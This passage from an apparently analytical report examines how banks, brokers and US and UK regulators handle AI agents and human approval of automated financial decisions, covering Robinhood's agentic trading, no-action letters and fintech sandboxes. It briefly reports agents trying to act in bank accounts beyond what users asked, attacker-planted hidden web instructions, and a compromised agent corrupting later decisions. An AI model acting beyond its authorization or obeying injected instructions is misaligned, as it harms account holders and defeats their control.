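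Morgan Stanley also blocked third-party agents, although a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the bank had seen no rogue ones. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocked them too. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said there were not many. These statements came shortly before and after Axios reported that some agents had tried to act in bank accounts in ways their users had not asked for.

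Some customers give an AI agent their login details. Banks typically flag and block the transactions that follow, according to an industry source cited by Dunya News, but these transactions do not count as unauthorized because the customer shared the credentials. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also emphasizes credentials, permissions and access to financial data.

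Blocking these agents keeps the customer in control of each payment, but a bank that blocks them may or may not still have loan officers approve its loans. Blocking may also serve the bank's commercial interests. Wurster said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and an agent that compares interest rates every morning might move a customer's savings elsewhere. Neither Wurster nor Dimon cited missing guidance as the reason in these reports.

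### Trading by customers' agents

By contrast, Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect an AI agent of their choice to a dedicated trading account. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI tools take actions on other companies' platforms. The service began as a beta test limited to trading shares.

Suppose a customer with $50,000 at Robinhood moves $2,000 into the agent's account and tells the agent to buy shares in chipmakers whenever they fall 5 percent in a day. The agent can spend only the $2,000. When it buys, the customer gets a notification on their phone and can see the trade in an activity feed. Unless the customer has asked to approve each order, they can review a trade only after it happens. If the agent has misunderstood the instruction, the customer can disconnect it, but they already own the shares.

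Accounts differ somewhat on when Robinhood's AI agents need a customer's approval. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* describes certain trades for which the agent must show a preview and wait for approval. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* describes trades and purchases without human approval for each transaction. Robinhood promised previews "when appropriate". Its help page, *Trading with your agent*, explains most of the difference, stating that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to trade that way.

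Other products soon followed, with different settings. Finder, a company that compares financial products, describes most of the arrangements below. The credit card terms come from Robinhood, and Schwab's policy is the one Wurster described.

| Product | Does a customer approve each action first? |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, with an outside agent | Only if the customer requires it; some customers still lack the approval feature |
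| Robinhood Agents, inside the app (announced in September) | Yes, by default |
| Robinhood's credit card for agents | Only if the customer opts in; the customer also sets a spending limit |
| SoFi's Composer | The customer reviews the strategy, and the software then carries it out |
| Schwab | It blocks unauthorized outside agents |

Webull, another broker, also lets customers use their own agents. It offers the service to all US clients and includes futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade. By the autumn, Robinhood had added options and cryptocurrency and was planning "Agent Loops", which would let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

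Robinhood reported that about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, according to Finder. That averages roughly $8,000 of trading per account, though the accounts may hold less because an agent can trade the same money many times. The figures do not show how many trades customers approved beforehand and how many they learned about only from a notification.

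Robinhood also differs from a bank in that the person who can stop approving decisions is the customer rather than an employee. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes the account as self-directed, meaning that the customer makes the investment decisions. No Robinhood employee approved each order before agents arrived, so the launch only allowed customers to give up their own approval.

### What the regulators of brokers have said

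The launch soon drew questions from Congress. On June 23, seven members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent a letter with 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026).

The representatives asked whether the SEC had given any broker or AI developer formal approval, no-action relief, an exemption or interpretive guidance before the launch. They also asked whether the SEC had consulted the platforms at all. Robinhood mentioned no such relief in its announcement. If the SEC gave none, brokers began agentic trading during a regulatory silence and did not need a safe harbor to do so.

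Several of the representatives' questions were about protecting customers. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended transaction logs, procedures for approving trades, or limits on funding and order size. They also asked whether a broker still owes its usual duties to a customer who uses a third-party agent, including the duty to act in the customer's best interest when recommending an investment, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

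The rest dealt mainly with how agents might fail. An agent could act on a rumor, on information it had made up, or on hidden instructions an attacker planted in a web page. Many agents trained on similar data could also sell the same shares at once and worsen a market fall.

The representatives asked the SEC for answers by July 31, but it does not appear to have published a reply. They also urged the agency to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

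The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers under the SEC, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. The report named agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for member firms to govern, according to Finder. Brokers therefore knew of their supervisor's concern when they launched. But the warning does not amount to a requirement for prior approval, and it leaves room for argument about agents that customers choose themselves. Robinhood's disclosures state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

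### Why some brokers moved faster than banks

The most important difference is probably who pays for mistakes. If a bank's agent lends $40,000 to a bakery that cannot repay it, the bank loses the money, but a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares bears the loss. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every order the agent places.

The yes-or-no model from the previous section can be used to estimate the size of this effect. With the same figures as before, a broker that would earn $5m a year from agentic accounts, pay $1m for the agents' mistakes and risk a $20m penalty would launch if p, the chance of that penalty, was below 20 percent. If customers paid for the mistakes instead, this threshold would rise only to 25 percent. But if the customers' acceptance of risk also halved the penalty, because fewer of them could bring a successful claim, the threshold would rise to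 50 percent. A disclaimer is therefore worth most to a broker if it also limits what courts and regulators can make the broker pay, and the SEC has not settled whether it does.

Robinhood's settings fit this explanation. Approval is on by default for the agents inside its app, which Robinhood would find harder to describe as someone else's product. It was still rolling out approval for outside agents months after launch. The reason could also be technical, since a company can add an approval screen to its own app more easily than to a connection with ten other companies' software.

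Supervisors are pushing banks in the other direction. Examiners are asking banks of all sizes how they govern the AI that the guidance leaves out, according to *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by CIMCON, which sells risk-management software. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that an umbrella group of state agencies published in September. Those agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six sources in reporting that federal and foreign banking regulators were also stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

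Banks thus lacked written guidance on agents but still faced regular questions about them. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners already had tools to make sure these systems operate safely (Harker (2026), *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). Banks also need their regulators' approval for other things, such as buying a rival, so an unhappy examiner can hurt a bank more than a fine would. Brokers have examiners too, but no published work has yet compared how hard bank and broker examiners press firms about agents.

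Politics may add to banks' caution, because a bank that removed its human reviewers in 2026 could face a much stricter law a year or two later. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies.

The legal default explains less of the difference, because brokers, like banks, may generally adopt new software unless a rule forbids it. However, a firm generally may not sell investment advice without registering as an adviser. When an outside agent is used in a self-directed account, the broker can argue that it only carries out orders. A bank cannot similarly distance itself from a loan it makes with its own money.

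Robinhood invited outside agents in while Schwab blocked them, even though both brokers answer to the SEC and FINRA and faced the same lack of guidance. That difference is hard to explain if brokers are treated as one group. The choice seems to have depended heavily on what each company wanted to sell and how much control it wanted to keep.

### Gaps in insurance

A firm may also hesitate because nobody else will pay for an agent's mistakes. American Banker reports that since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies by using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording. Software suppliers may cover little of the loss, since their contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees.

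Suppose a bank pays $300,000 a year for an agent that sends $4m to the wrong accounts, and the bank cannot get the money back. The supplier owes at most $300,000, so without insurance the bank loses at least $3.7m. That loss would be minor for a bank as large as JPMorgan, but it could wipe out a small bank's profit for the year. The insurance gap should therefore restrain small banks more than large ones.

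The new clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies probably restrain lending less than they first appear to. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, while banks usually insure against professional mistakes and fraud under other policies. Insurers can also choose whether to use the clauses. If a policy excludes any loss that involves generative AI, an officer's approval may not restore cover. The bank would then have a reason to avoid the technology but no extra reason to keep the officer.

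An insurer could change this by covering AI losses only when a person had approved the decision in advance. The bank would then have to keep human approval in place to be covered, whatever its regulator did.

### Do banks keep people because the systems make mistakes?

Banks may keep people overseeing AI agents because the agents still make mistakes, and missing guidance may have little to do with it. Much of the evidence fits this view. UK firms used AI mostly where mistakes mattered little, and US banks concentrated on productivity and customer service. Errors can also spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. American Banker cites a finding from Galileo AI, a company that tests AI systems, that one compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours.

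But the agents that Robinhood's customers use make mistakes too. Robinhood warns customers that agents can misread instructions, rely on outdated information and behave unexpectedly, yet it lets the agents trade without approval. Many of them run on Claude or ChatGPT, which a bank could also use. So the risk of errors does not by itself lead a firm to keep a person overseeing the agent, and it matters far more to a firm that has to pay for those errors.

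The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the missing guidance. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons and may not discriminate, whether or not a person made the decision, whereas nobody has to explain why a customer's agent sold a share. A bank might keep its loan officers because these older laws are clear and it doubts that an agent can comply with them.

Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing banks with different supervisors. National banks got the OCC's framework in November 2026, while state-chartered banks answer to other agencies but can buy the same AI models. If prior approval falls at the same rate in both groups, better systems are the more likely cause. If it falls mainly at national banks, the framework probably contributed. Researchers would need to match banks by size, since most of the largest are national banks, and account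 for the playbook that state examiners received two months before the framework.

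## How do no-action letters work, and have they let firms automate?

A firm that doesn't want to rely on regulatory silence can ask the agency's staff for a no-action letter. In the earlier model, a letter makes the firm think a penalty is less likely, which should make removing human reviewers more attractive. But letters come with conditions, which can slow changes to an AI system or require a person to stay involved.

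### From request to withdrawal

Suppose a fund company wants to offer investors an AI agent that answers questions about its funds. The company doesn't know whether the answers would count as investment advice, which would bring extra duties, so it writes to the SEC's staff.

The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* lists what a request should contain, under procedures that date from 1971. The company must cite the exact part of the statute, name everyone involved, and give all the facts the staff need to reach a conclusion. It must also explain why it thinks there is a problem and what it thinks the answer is. The staff will not answer hypothetical questions or requests from unnamed companies. The fund company must therefore describe its agent in detail to the agency that could later bring a case against it.

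A request should also cover only the situation at hand, not everything that might happen later. This limit suits a one-off share sale better than an AI system, which the company may replace with a newer model within months.

Staff lawyers study the request and may ask for more facts. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its request, so published letters probably make the staff look more generous than they are. If the staff agree, their reply usually describes the facts, discusses the law and concludes that they would not recommend enforcement action, according to the SEC's *No-Action Letters*.

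That conclusion depends on the facts and promises in the request, which in effect become conditions. If the fund company promised that its agent would never recommend a particular fund, and that an employee would read a sample of the agent's answers every week, it would lose the letter's protection by breaking either promise.

The staff sometimes let other firms rely on a letter if their facts are substantially similar. A rival fund company could copy the arrangement, but it would have to judge for itself whether using a different AI model changed the facts.

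The letter does not bind the courts or the Commission, the group of up to five presidential appointees who head the SEC. The staff only recommend cases, and the commissioners decide whether to bring them. The Commission has usually honored its staff's letters, though. Courts have less reason to follow them, and an investor who lost money because of the agent's answers could still sue.

Courts have become less willing to accept even the Commission's view of the law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) describes a later enforcement case in which a federal appeals court interpreted "investment adviser" for itself. The fund company's question is about nearly the same term, so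 a favorable letter might not help it much in court.

SEC staff can also withdraw no-action letters. Carlton Fields' *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question* describes how they withdrew two in September 2018 through a short notice. For fourteen years, the letters had helped investment advisers show that they were acting in clients' interests when they used outside firms to help them vote at company meetings.

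Agencies may now find it harder to withdraw a no-action letter. In July 2023 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, stopped the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, from shutting down the election-betting site PredictIt while a lawsuit continued. The court compared withdrawing PredictIt's letter to revoking a license, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* (2023). The ruling would benefit a firm that has rebuilt its operations around a letter, though agencies might respond by granting fewer letters.

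### How letters harden into practice

A no-action letter can guide a whole industry. In February 2004, SEC staff let brokers rely on investment advisers to check the identity of customers they shared. The relief was temporary, but the staff has extended it so often that a newer compliance officer could easily mistake it for a permanent rule. The SEC lists letters to the brokers' trade association every year or two, most recently in December 2025.

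*Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998) found that many judges treated staff letters as interchangeable with the full Commission's official interpretations and deferred to them without analyzing the law themselves. Nagy argued that judges should examine a letter's reasoning before deferring to it. *Loper Bright* makes automatic deference harder to defend, but a firm deciding what is safe will still read the letters its competitors received. *Suing the SEC* (2026) attributes much of the agency's practical power to safe harbors, informal rules and the conditions it attaches to its discretion.

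The first letter about an AI agent could therefore influence many companies besides the one that asked for it. If the letter required an employee to check 5 percent of the agent's answers, other firms' lawyers might start recommending 5 percent too, even if no one had tested that figure.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has complained that no-action relief has become "secret law", as Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says 'No-Action' Relief Has Become Secret Law* reports. The SEC publishes its letters, so her complaint applies better to the informal advice that staff give firms. But a published letter can also have hidden conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) first letter to the lender Upstart relied on a confidential compliance plan, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network* shows. Rivals could see what protection Upstart had received, but not everything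 it had promised in return.

ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, was much more positive in 1970. It called the SEC's process for people selling unregistered stock "an outstanding example of administrative accessibility and pragmatism" because sellers could readily find out whether a sale was allowed. But it also recommended telling the public more about the staff's interpretations, which partly supports Peirce's point.

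Letters to single companies also invite accusations of favoritism. The staff can reduce the unfairness by extending relief to everyone in the same position. But relief for a whole market looks more like a rule, and lawyers told Bloomberg Law that fear of lawsuits could make staff hesitate to grant it.

Two manufacturers' associations brought such a lawsuit in September 2023. SEC staff had issued three letters that delayed enforcement of a disclosure rule for bonds, the last until January 2025. The associations argued that nothing before the first letter had indicated that the rule covered bonds, and that the staff had never properly explained why it did. On this view, the staff had made new law through a letter that appeared only to delay enforcement.

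In the PredictIt case, the CFTC answered similar criticism by arguing that exposing letters to court challenges would discourage agencies from writing them and push firms into slower, more expensive procedures. The delay would be a serious problem for AI, since a formal rule could take longer to write than a model stays in use. Still, formal action can be quick when the commissioners want it. Within two months of the manufacturers' lawsuit, the SEC exempted many of the disputed bonds by order.

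### Automated advisers grew without a letter

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, asks customers about their finances and risk tolerance, chooses a mix of funds, and trades to keep that mix on target. If a customer agreed to hold 60 percent in shares and a rising market pushes this to 65 percent, the software sells some shares and buys bonds without anyone approving the trade first.

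These services started under existing law. Betterment opened to the public in 2010, and Wealthfront launched its automated service in 2011. Both registered with the SEC as investment advisers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires advisers to serve their clients' interests, but does not require a person to approve each trade a client has authorized the adviser to make. Since 2002, an SEC rule had made special provision for advisers that work through a website.

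By mid-2016 Betterment managed more than $5 billion, and Schwab and Vanguard had launched competing services. The SEC's staff did not publish their guidance on robo-advisers until February 2017. It confirmed that the Advisers Act applied, waived no requirements, and suggested how firms could explain their algorithms, ask customers enough questions and test their software. Betterment reached $10 billion that July, but it was already growing quickly and share prices were rising, so the guidance may have contributed little.

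One older safe harbor did require some human involvement. A firm that manages many accounts in the same way can resemble a mutual fund, which has to follow stricter rules. Rule 3a-4, which the SEC adopted in 1997, protects such a firm from being treated as a fund if it meets several conditions, including that people who know the client's account are reasonably available to discuss it. The 2017 guidance included a reminder to robo-advisers to consider this rule. A firm could meet the availability condition with knowledgeable staff on a phone line and still let its software make every trade.

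In April 2016, Massachusetts's securities regulator warned that a fully automated adviser might be unable to meet an adviser's duties to its clients. But states mainly supervise smaller advisers, and the warning did not stop the large ones. When the SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers in 2018, it accused Wealthfront of making false statements about its tax strategy and its advertising, not of trading without human approval.

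The assets these firms managed measure market growth, not how far software replaced people. Many customers had never had a human adviser, and Betterment began selling access to human advisers in early 2017. Still, the history shows that autonomous operation could spread without special relief, because a registered adviser could generally choose its own tools.

### Upstart and the cost of keeping a letter

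Upstart runs an online platform that makes loans through partner banks. Its model supplements credit history with other information, including applicants' education and jobs. The company had used this approach since 2014 but faced legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. Information that looks neutral can still lead a model to reject more applicants from a protected group.

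In 2017 Upstart became the first company to receive a letter under the CFPB's new policy, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). Staff wrote that they had "no intention to recommend initiation of an enforcement or supervisory action" over how the Act applied to the model. The CFPB renewed the letter for three years in November 2020.

In August 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had reported under the first letter. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a model that used only traditional credit information, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. The 16 percent is a relative difference, so a rate of 20 percent would fall to about 16.8 percent. But the results compare two models, so they don't measure the effect of removing human reviewers.

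Upstart's reports to investors are more useful here because they give the share of loans that need no human involvement by the company, from the first rate request to funding. That share rose from zero in late 2016 to about 70 percent in the third quarter of 2020. In 2021 the partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. After the letter ended in June 2022, the automated share kept rising, to more than 80 percent by the end of that year and about 90 percent in 2024.

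Much of the increase came while Upstart had a letter, so the letter may have helped, for instance by reassuring cautious partner banks. But it covered discrimination by the model, while the people still involved in a loan mostly checked documents and confirmed applicants' identity and income. Better fraud detection could have replaced those people under any legal arrangement. The later rise is also hard to interpret, because Upstart's lending fell sharply in 2022 and the remaining borrowers may have been easier to verify. The figures show only that automation did not depend on keeping the letter.

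Upstart gave up its 2020 no-action letter because the letter required it to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model. On April 13, 2022, Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended it on May 30, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) explains. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and terminated it on June 8.

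According to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart's reason was that it had to respond promptly to the "rapid pace of change in credit markets". Interest rates were rising at the time, and a model trained on earlier borrowers could soon misjudge new ones. The letter therefore seems to have slowed this change by up to eight weeks. How long Upstart's earlier changes had to wait is not public.

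The figures from the earlier worked example show why a lender might make this choice. A letter that lowers the chance of a $20m penalty from 30 percent to 10 percent is worth $4m a year. Suppose each significant change to the model waits two months for review, and each month of delay costs $1m. A lender that makes one such change a year loses $2m to delay and should keep the letter, but one that makes three loses $6m and should give it up. A letter with this condition is therefore worth least to the firms whose models change fastest.

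Upstart may also have expected less from the letter. A month earlier, Banking Dive reported, the CFPB had announced that it would put less emphasis on its no-action letters and its sandbox, which it said had "proved to be ineffective". The CFPB had a good reason to want time for its review, since new variables can introduce discrimination that the previous version lacked. The review was a human check on the model as a whole rather than on individual loans. By leaving, Upstart escaped that check but also lost its protection under the Act.

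### Crypto interfaces and the person who starts the trade

On April 13, 2026, SEC staff issued a statement offering relief to a whole category of firms that provide websites and apps for trading crypto asset securities, such as shares recorded on a blockchain. Someone who brings about securities trades for others generally has to register as a broker. The staff will not object if a provider of one of these interfaces doesn't register, as long as it meets twelve conditions. Pillsbury contrasts this with a normal no-action letter, which covers one party and one set of facts. In the terms used earlier, the statement is guidance that contains a safe harbor.

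Suppose a user wants to buy $500 worth of tokenized shares at no more than $50 each. The user enters those terms, and the interface turns them into code that the blockchain can process. Nothing happens until the user signs the transaction in a wallet that only they control.

Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reproduces the conditions in full, and most of them keep the decision with that user. Users must be able to change any default setting, and the interface must provide educational material to help them. It must let them see other available routes for the trade and sort them by objective factors such as price. It may not call a route the "best price", and the provider may not encourage any specific trade. The software may use only objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and that others can verify. The interface may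 not exercise "any control or discretion" over a trade apart from the functions the statement describes.

The other conditions mainly address conflicts of interest. The provider may choose default trading venues, but it must vet them and disclose any it owns, and it may not give its own venues better terms. It must charge users a fixed fee that doesn't depend on what they buy or where. It must also publish information on nine subjects and a warning that the SEC has not registered it for this activity.

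An AI agent that watched the market and decided when to buy would break the condition on discretion, so its provider could not use the safe harbor and might have to register as a broker. Even an AI that only translated plain English into a trade could have trouble, because it is hard to verify how a language model will interpret a request. The relief therefore allows a provider to operate without registering only if the user has given prior approval. Robinhood, which was already a registered broker, did not need the relief when it opened accounts to customers' agents six weeks later.

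But the user may sign whatever appears on the screen without much thought. Pillsbury notes that many existing interfaces work out the best route and fill in the details, leaving the user only a nominal choice. This makes it unclear whether they are displaying a route, which the statement permits, or routing an order, which it does not.

The safe harbor may also attract few firms. Fallon, Wink and colleagues expect many providers to struggle with full compliance, particularly with auditing venues continuously. The relief does not settle whether a provider might count as an exchange, and it lapses in April 2031 unless the Commission acts. Peirce welcomed the statement but would prefer something more permanent. No one appears to have counted yet how many interfaces meet the conditions, or how many providers dropped automated features to meet them.

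### The SEC's invitations on AI

The SEC has repeatedly encouraged firms to ask about AI. On December 2, 2025, Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, told lawyers that this was "the Commission that you have been waiting for" if they wanted to innovate. According to Proskauer, he also listed unresolved questions: whether an AI agent's answer is marketing or investment advice, when the AI system itself might have to register, and who is liable if its advice is wrong.

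In February 2026 Daly went further and invited requests for pilot programs or no-action letters, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). One of his ideas was an AI agent that would answer investors' questions from a fund's documents, much like the fund company's agent described above. He acknowledged that fear of liability was slowing the use of AI in investment management.

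In January he suggested that AI could help investment advisers decide how to vote at company meetings, but he said that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). A firm seeking relief for a fully autonomous agent might therefore expect the staff to attach a condition about human review.

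No letter specifically about AI appears to have followed by early December 2026. In October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The SEC also scheduled a roundtable for November 9 on AI and machine-readable data, but AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a forum for discussion rather than a new rule.

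Firms may have asked for letters without success, or may still be waiting for answers. They may also see little to gain, because a letter would not protect them from investor lawsuits, which are a large part of the liability Daly described. To get one, they would have to reveal their plans, and a letter that covered one version of a model might not cover the next.

A registered adviser may also be able to go ahead without asking the staff, as Betterment did. Advisers had more reason to ask about crypto custody, because the rules on who may hold clients' assets did not clearly allow them to keep crypto with state-chartered trust companies, and a mistake could have breached those rules. Firms asked for relief, and the staff granted it in a letter that Daly cited as an example of progress. An adviser considering an AI agent faces several open questions, but there may be no rule that stops it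 from starting.

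## Did fintech sandboxes speed up new firms, and did they remove people?

A no-action letter helps a firm that could already operate but fears a penalty. Many financial start-ups, by contrast, cannot legally serve customers until a regulator authorizes them, and investors may hold back until then. A sandbox lets a start-up begin with a small, supervised test on real customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

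### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five entry tests. A firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK. Its idea must be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need the sandbox and be ready to start testing. The need test means that the sandbox mostly attracts firms that the rules were holding back, so it is a poor guide to what permission would change at a bank that is already allowed to use an AI agent in its lending department.

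Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test. The legal tool the FCA used most in the first year was restricted authorization, which permits a regulated activity up to the volumes in the test plan. The FCA can also waive a rule, give the firm individual guidance, or issue a no-action letter.

Suppose a start-up wants to sell automated pension advice. A restricted authorization might let it advise up to 200 people over six months, with requirements proportionate to a test of that size. Some firms found even this too demanding. Several that wanted to issue insurance could not meet the initial requirements for insurers, and their alternative was to sell policies backed by an established insurer.

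Every firm needs an exit plan that lets it end the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm used its plan because too few customers signed up. The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. It required extra capital from a company that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days, and it often required firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee full refunds of lost funds. For automated advice, the extra safeguard was usually a human adviser.

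When the test ends, the firm writes a final report and leaves the sandbox. It may then seek full authorization, change its plans or give up. The FCA originally admitted firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year, but firms have been able to apply at any time since 2021.

By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 sandbox applications, or 27 percent, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* review. It had accepted 50 of the first 146, so the rate for later applicants was about 25 percent. Nine of the first 50 firms accepted never ran a test, in some cases because they could not find the partners they needed. The FCA also saw banks refuse accounts to sandbox firms, which stopped some firms from testing as planned.

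The FCA concluded in 2017 that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of reaching the market. It based this on what firms told it and did not compare their launch dates with those of similar firms outside the sandbox. Three-quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving toward a wider launch. But the FCA had chosen firms that were ready to test, so many of them might have launched anyway.

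### Evidence that entry helped firms raise money

Economists have looked for a better comparison by measuring money raised instead of launch dates. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. It also found that entry improved firms' survival rates and increased patenting.

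An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), explains the funding results in detail. Its data come from PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and cover the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. In that time 118 firms entered the sandbox in five groups, and 56 remained after the researchers removed large companies and firms with missing information.

The staggered entry dates gave the researchers a comparison group. They could compare a firm that had just entered with firms that would enter later. The FCA accepted both, so the result is less likely to come from a difference in quality between accepted and rejected firms. In simplified form, they estimated

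funding = β × after entry + firm effect + quarter effect + error.

"After entry" is 0 before a firm enters the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect controls for a company's permanent traits, such as a well-connected founder, and the quarter effect controls for booms and slumps that affect every firm. β then measures how much a firm's funding changed when it entered, compared with firms that had not yet entered.

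Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about 50 percent of the average chance of 6.1 percent. The 15 percent increase in the amount raised is less certain than it looks. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount. With so many zeros, the size of the estimate depends partly on whether the data are in dollars or millions of dollars. The result for the chance of raising capital does not have this problem.

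Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 of the sandbox firms to 158 similar firms that never entered, and got almost the same results. The benefit peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

They suggest that acceptance by the FCA may reassure investors who know little about a firm, which would explain why small and young firms gained most and why more of the money came from new and foreign investors. The sandbox may also reduce legal uncertainty. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

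### Why another study found no gain

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five groups and reached a different conclusion. They matched each sandbox firm to a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year, and separated two effects:

funding = β × ever admitted + γ × after entry + industry effect + quarter effect + controls + error.

Here β measures how sandbox firms differ from outsiders in general, and γ measures how they change after entry. Suppose a sandbox firm raises £1m a year before and after entering, while a similar outsider raises £600,000. Then β captures the £400,000 gap and γ is zero, because the FCA picked a firm that already raised more and the sandbox did not increase the amount.

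Their results were similar to this example. Sandbox firms had more employees and were somewhat more likely to raise capital than their matches, but they did not do significantly better after entry than before it.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 (54 when matched) | 38 |
| Comparison firms | Later entrants, or 158 matched outsiders | 38 matched outsiders |
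| Sandbox firms' general advantage in the chance of raising capital each quarter | Removed by the firm effects | 4.6 percentage points |
| Change in that chance after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not statistically significant |

The two studies conflict less than the bottom row suggests. With only 38 sandbox firms, Hellmann and colleagues' estimate of a 1.4-point fall is very imprecise. Its t-statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, and the gain that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. Hellmann and colleagues' failure to find a benefit therefore doesn't rule one out.

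They also followed firms for up to three years after entry, which would dilute a temporary benefit. If entry raised a firm's chance of funding by 6 percentage points for one year and then had no effect, a one-year follow-up would show a gain of 6 points, while a three-year follow-up would show an average gain of 2. The other study's data ended soon after the last groups had entered, so early gains counted for more.

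The two studies also used different comparison firms. Hellmann and colleagues drew theirs from a database of high-growth companies, where receiving an equity investment is one way to be listed. These firms raised capital in about 13 percent of quarters, roughly twice the average in the study by Cornelli and colleagues. Hellmann and colleagues themselves point to the statistical controls, because only Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with a firm's age, location and other characteristics.

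The sandbox probably helped some firms raise money sooner, though the evidence comes from a few dozen companies. These firms already had part of their advantage before they entered.

Hellmann and colleagues found clearer benefits for firms outside the sandbox. When one more company from an industry entered the sandbox, the number of new high-growth companies founded in that industry was about 9 percent higher two quarters later. The number raising capital was about 4 percent higher after a year. Most of the other quarters they checked showed no significant change, so the timing may be partly chance. But they found no similar rise before companies entered, which makes it less likely that the FCA was choosing firms from industries that were already growing.

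Imitation could explain this. Hellmann and colleagues describe how an early crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could qualify by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. A way of automating advice could also spread through an industry once a regulator accepts it, much as no-action letters have influenced firms other than their recipients.

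Funding and entry are only indirect evidence about autonomy. The sandbox firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied averaged about 19 employees before entering the sandbox and 25 afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. These headcounts don't show how much of the firms' advice employees approved.

### Advisers behind the automated advice

The FCA's 2017 report is more useful on this question because it describes what people did during the tests. Several firms tested robo-advice about debt as well as investments. The FCA worried that the software would give unsuitable advice, so it made firms add safeguards before they started. In most cases, qualified advisers checked the software's output.

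In one test, an experienced adviser was present when the customer received the advice and could correct it first. These corrections protected the customer, and the firm could also use them to improve the algorithm, which might then need less checking. If advisers had changed 30 of the first 100 recommendations and only two of the last 100, the firm would have had a good argument for ending the checks. The FCA did not publish such figures.

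Another firm was testing "the automation of the end-to-end advice process". A customer filled in an online questionnaire and automatically received a report recommending what to do. A qualified adviser then checked the report, and the firm told customers not to act on it until they got a second message confirming that the advice was suitable.

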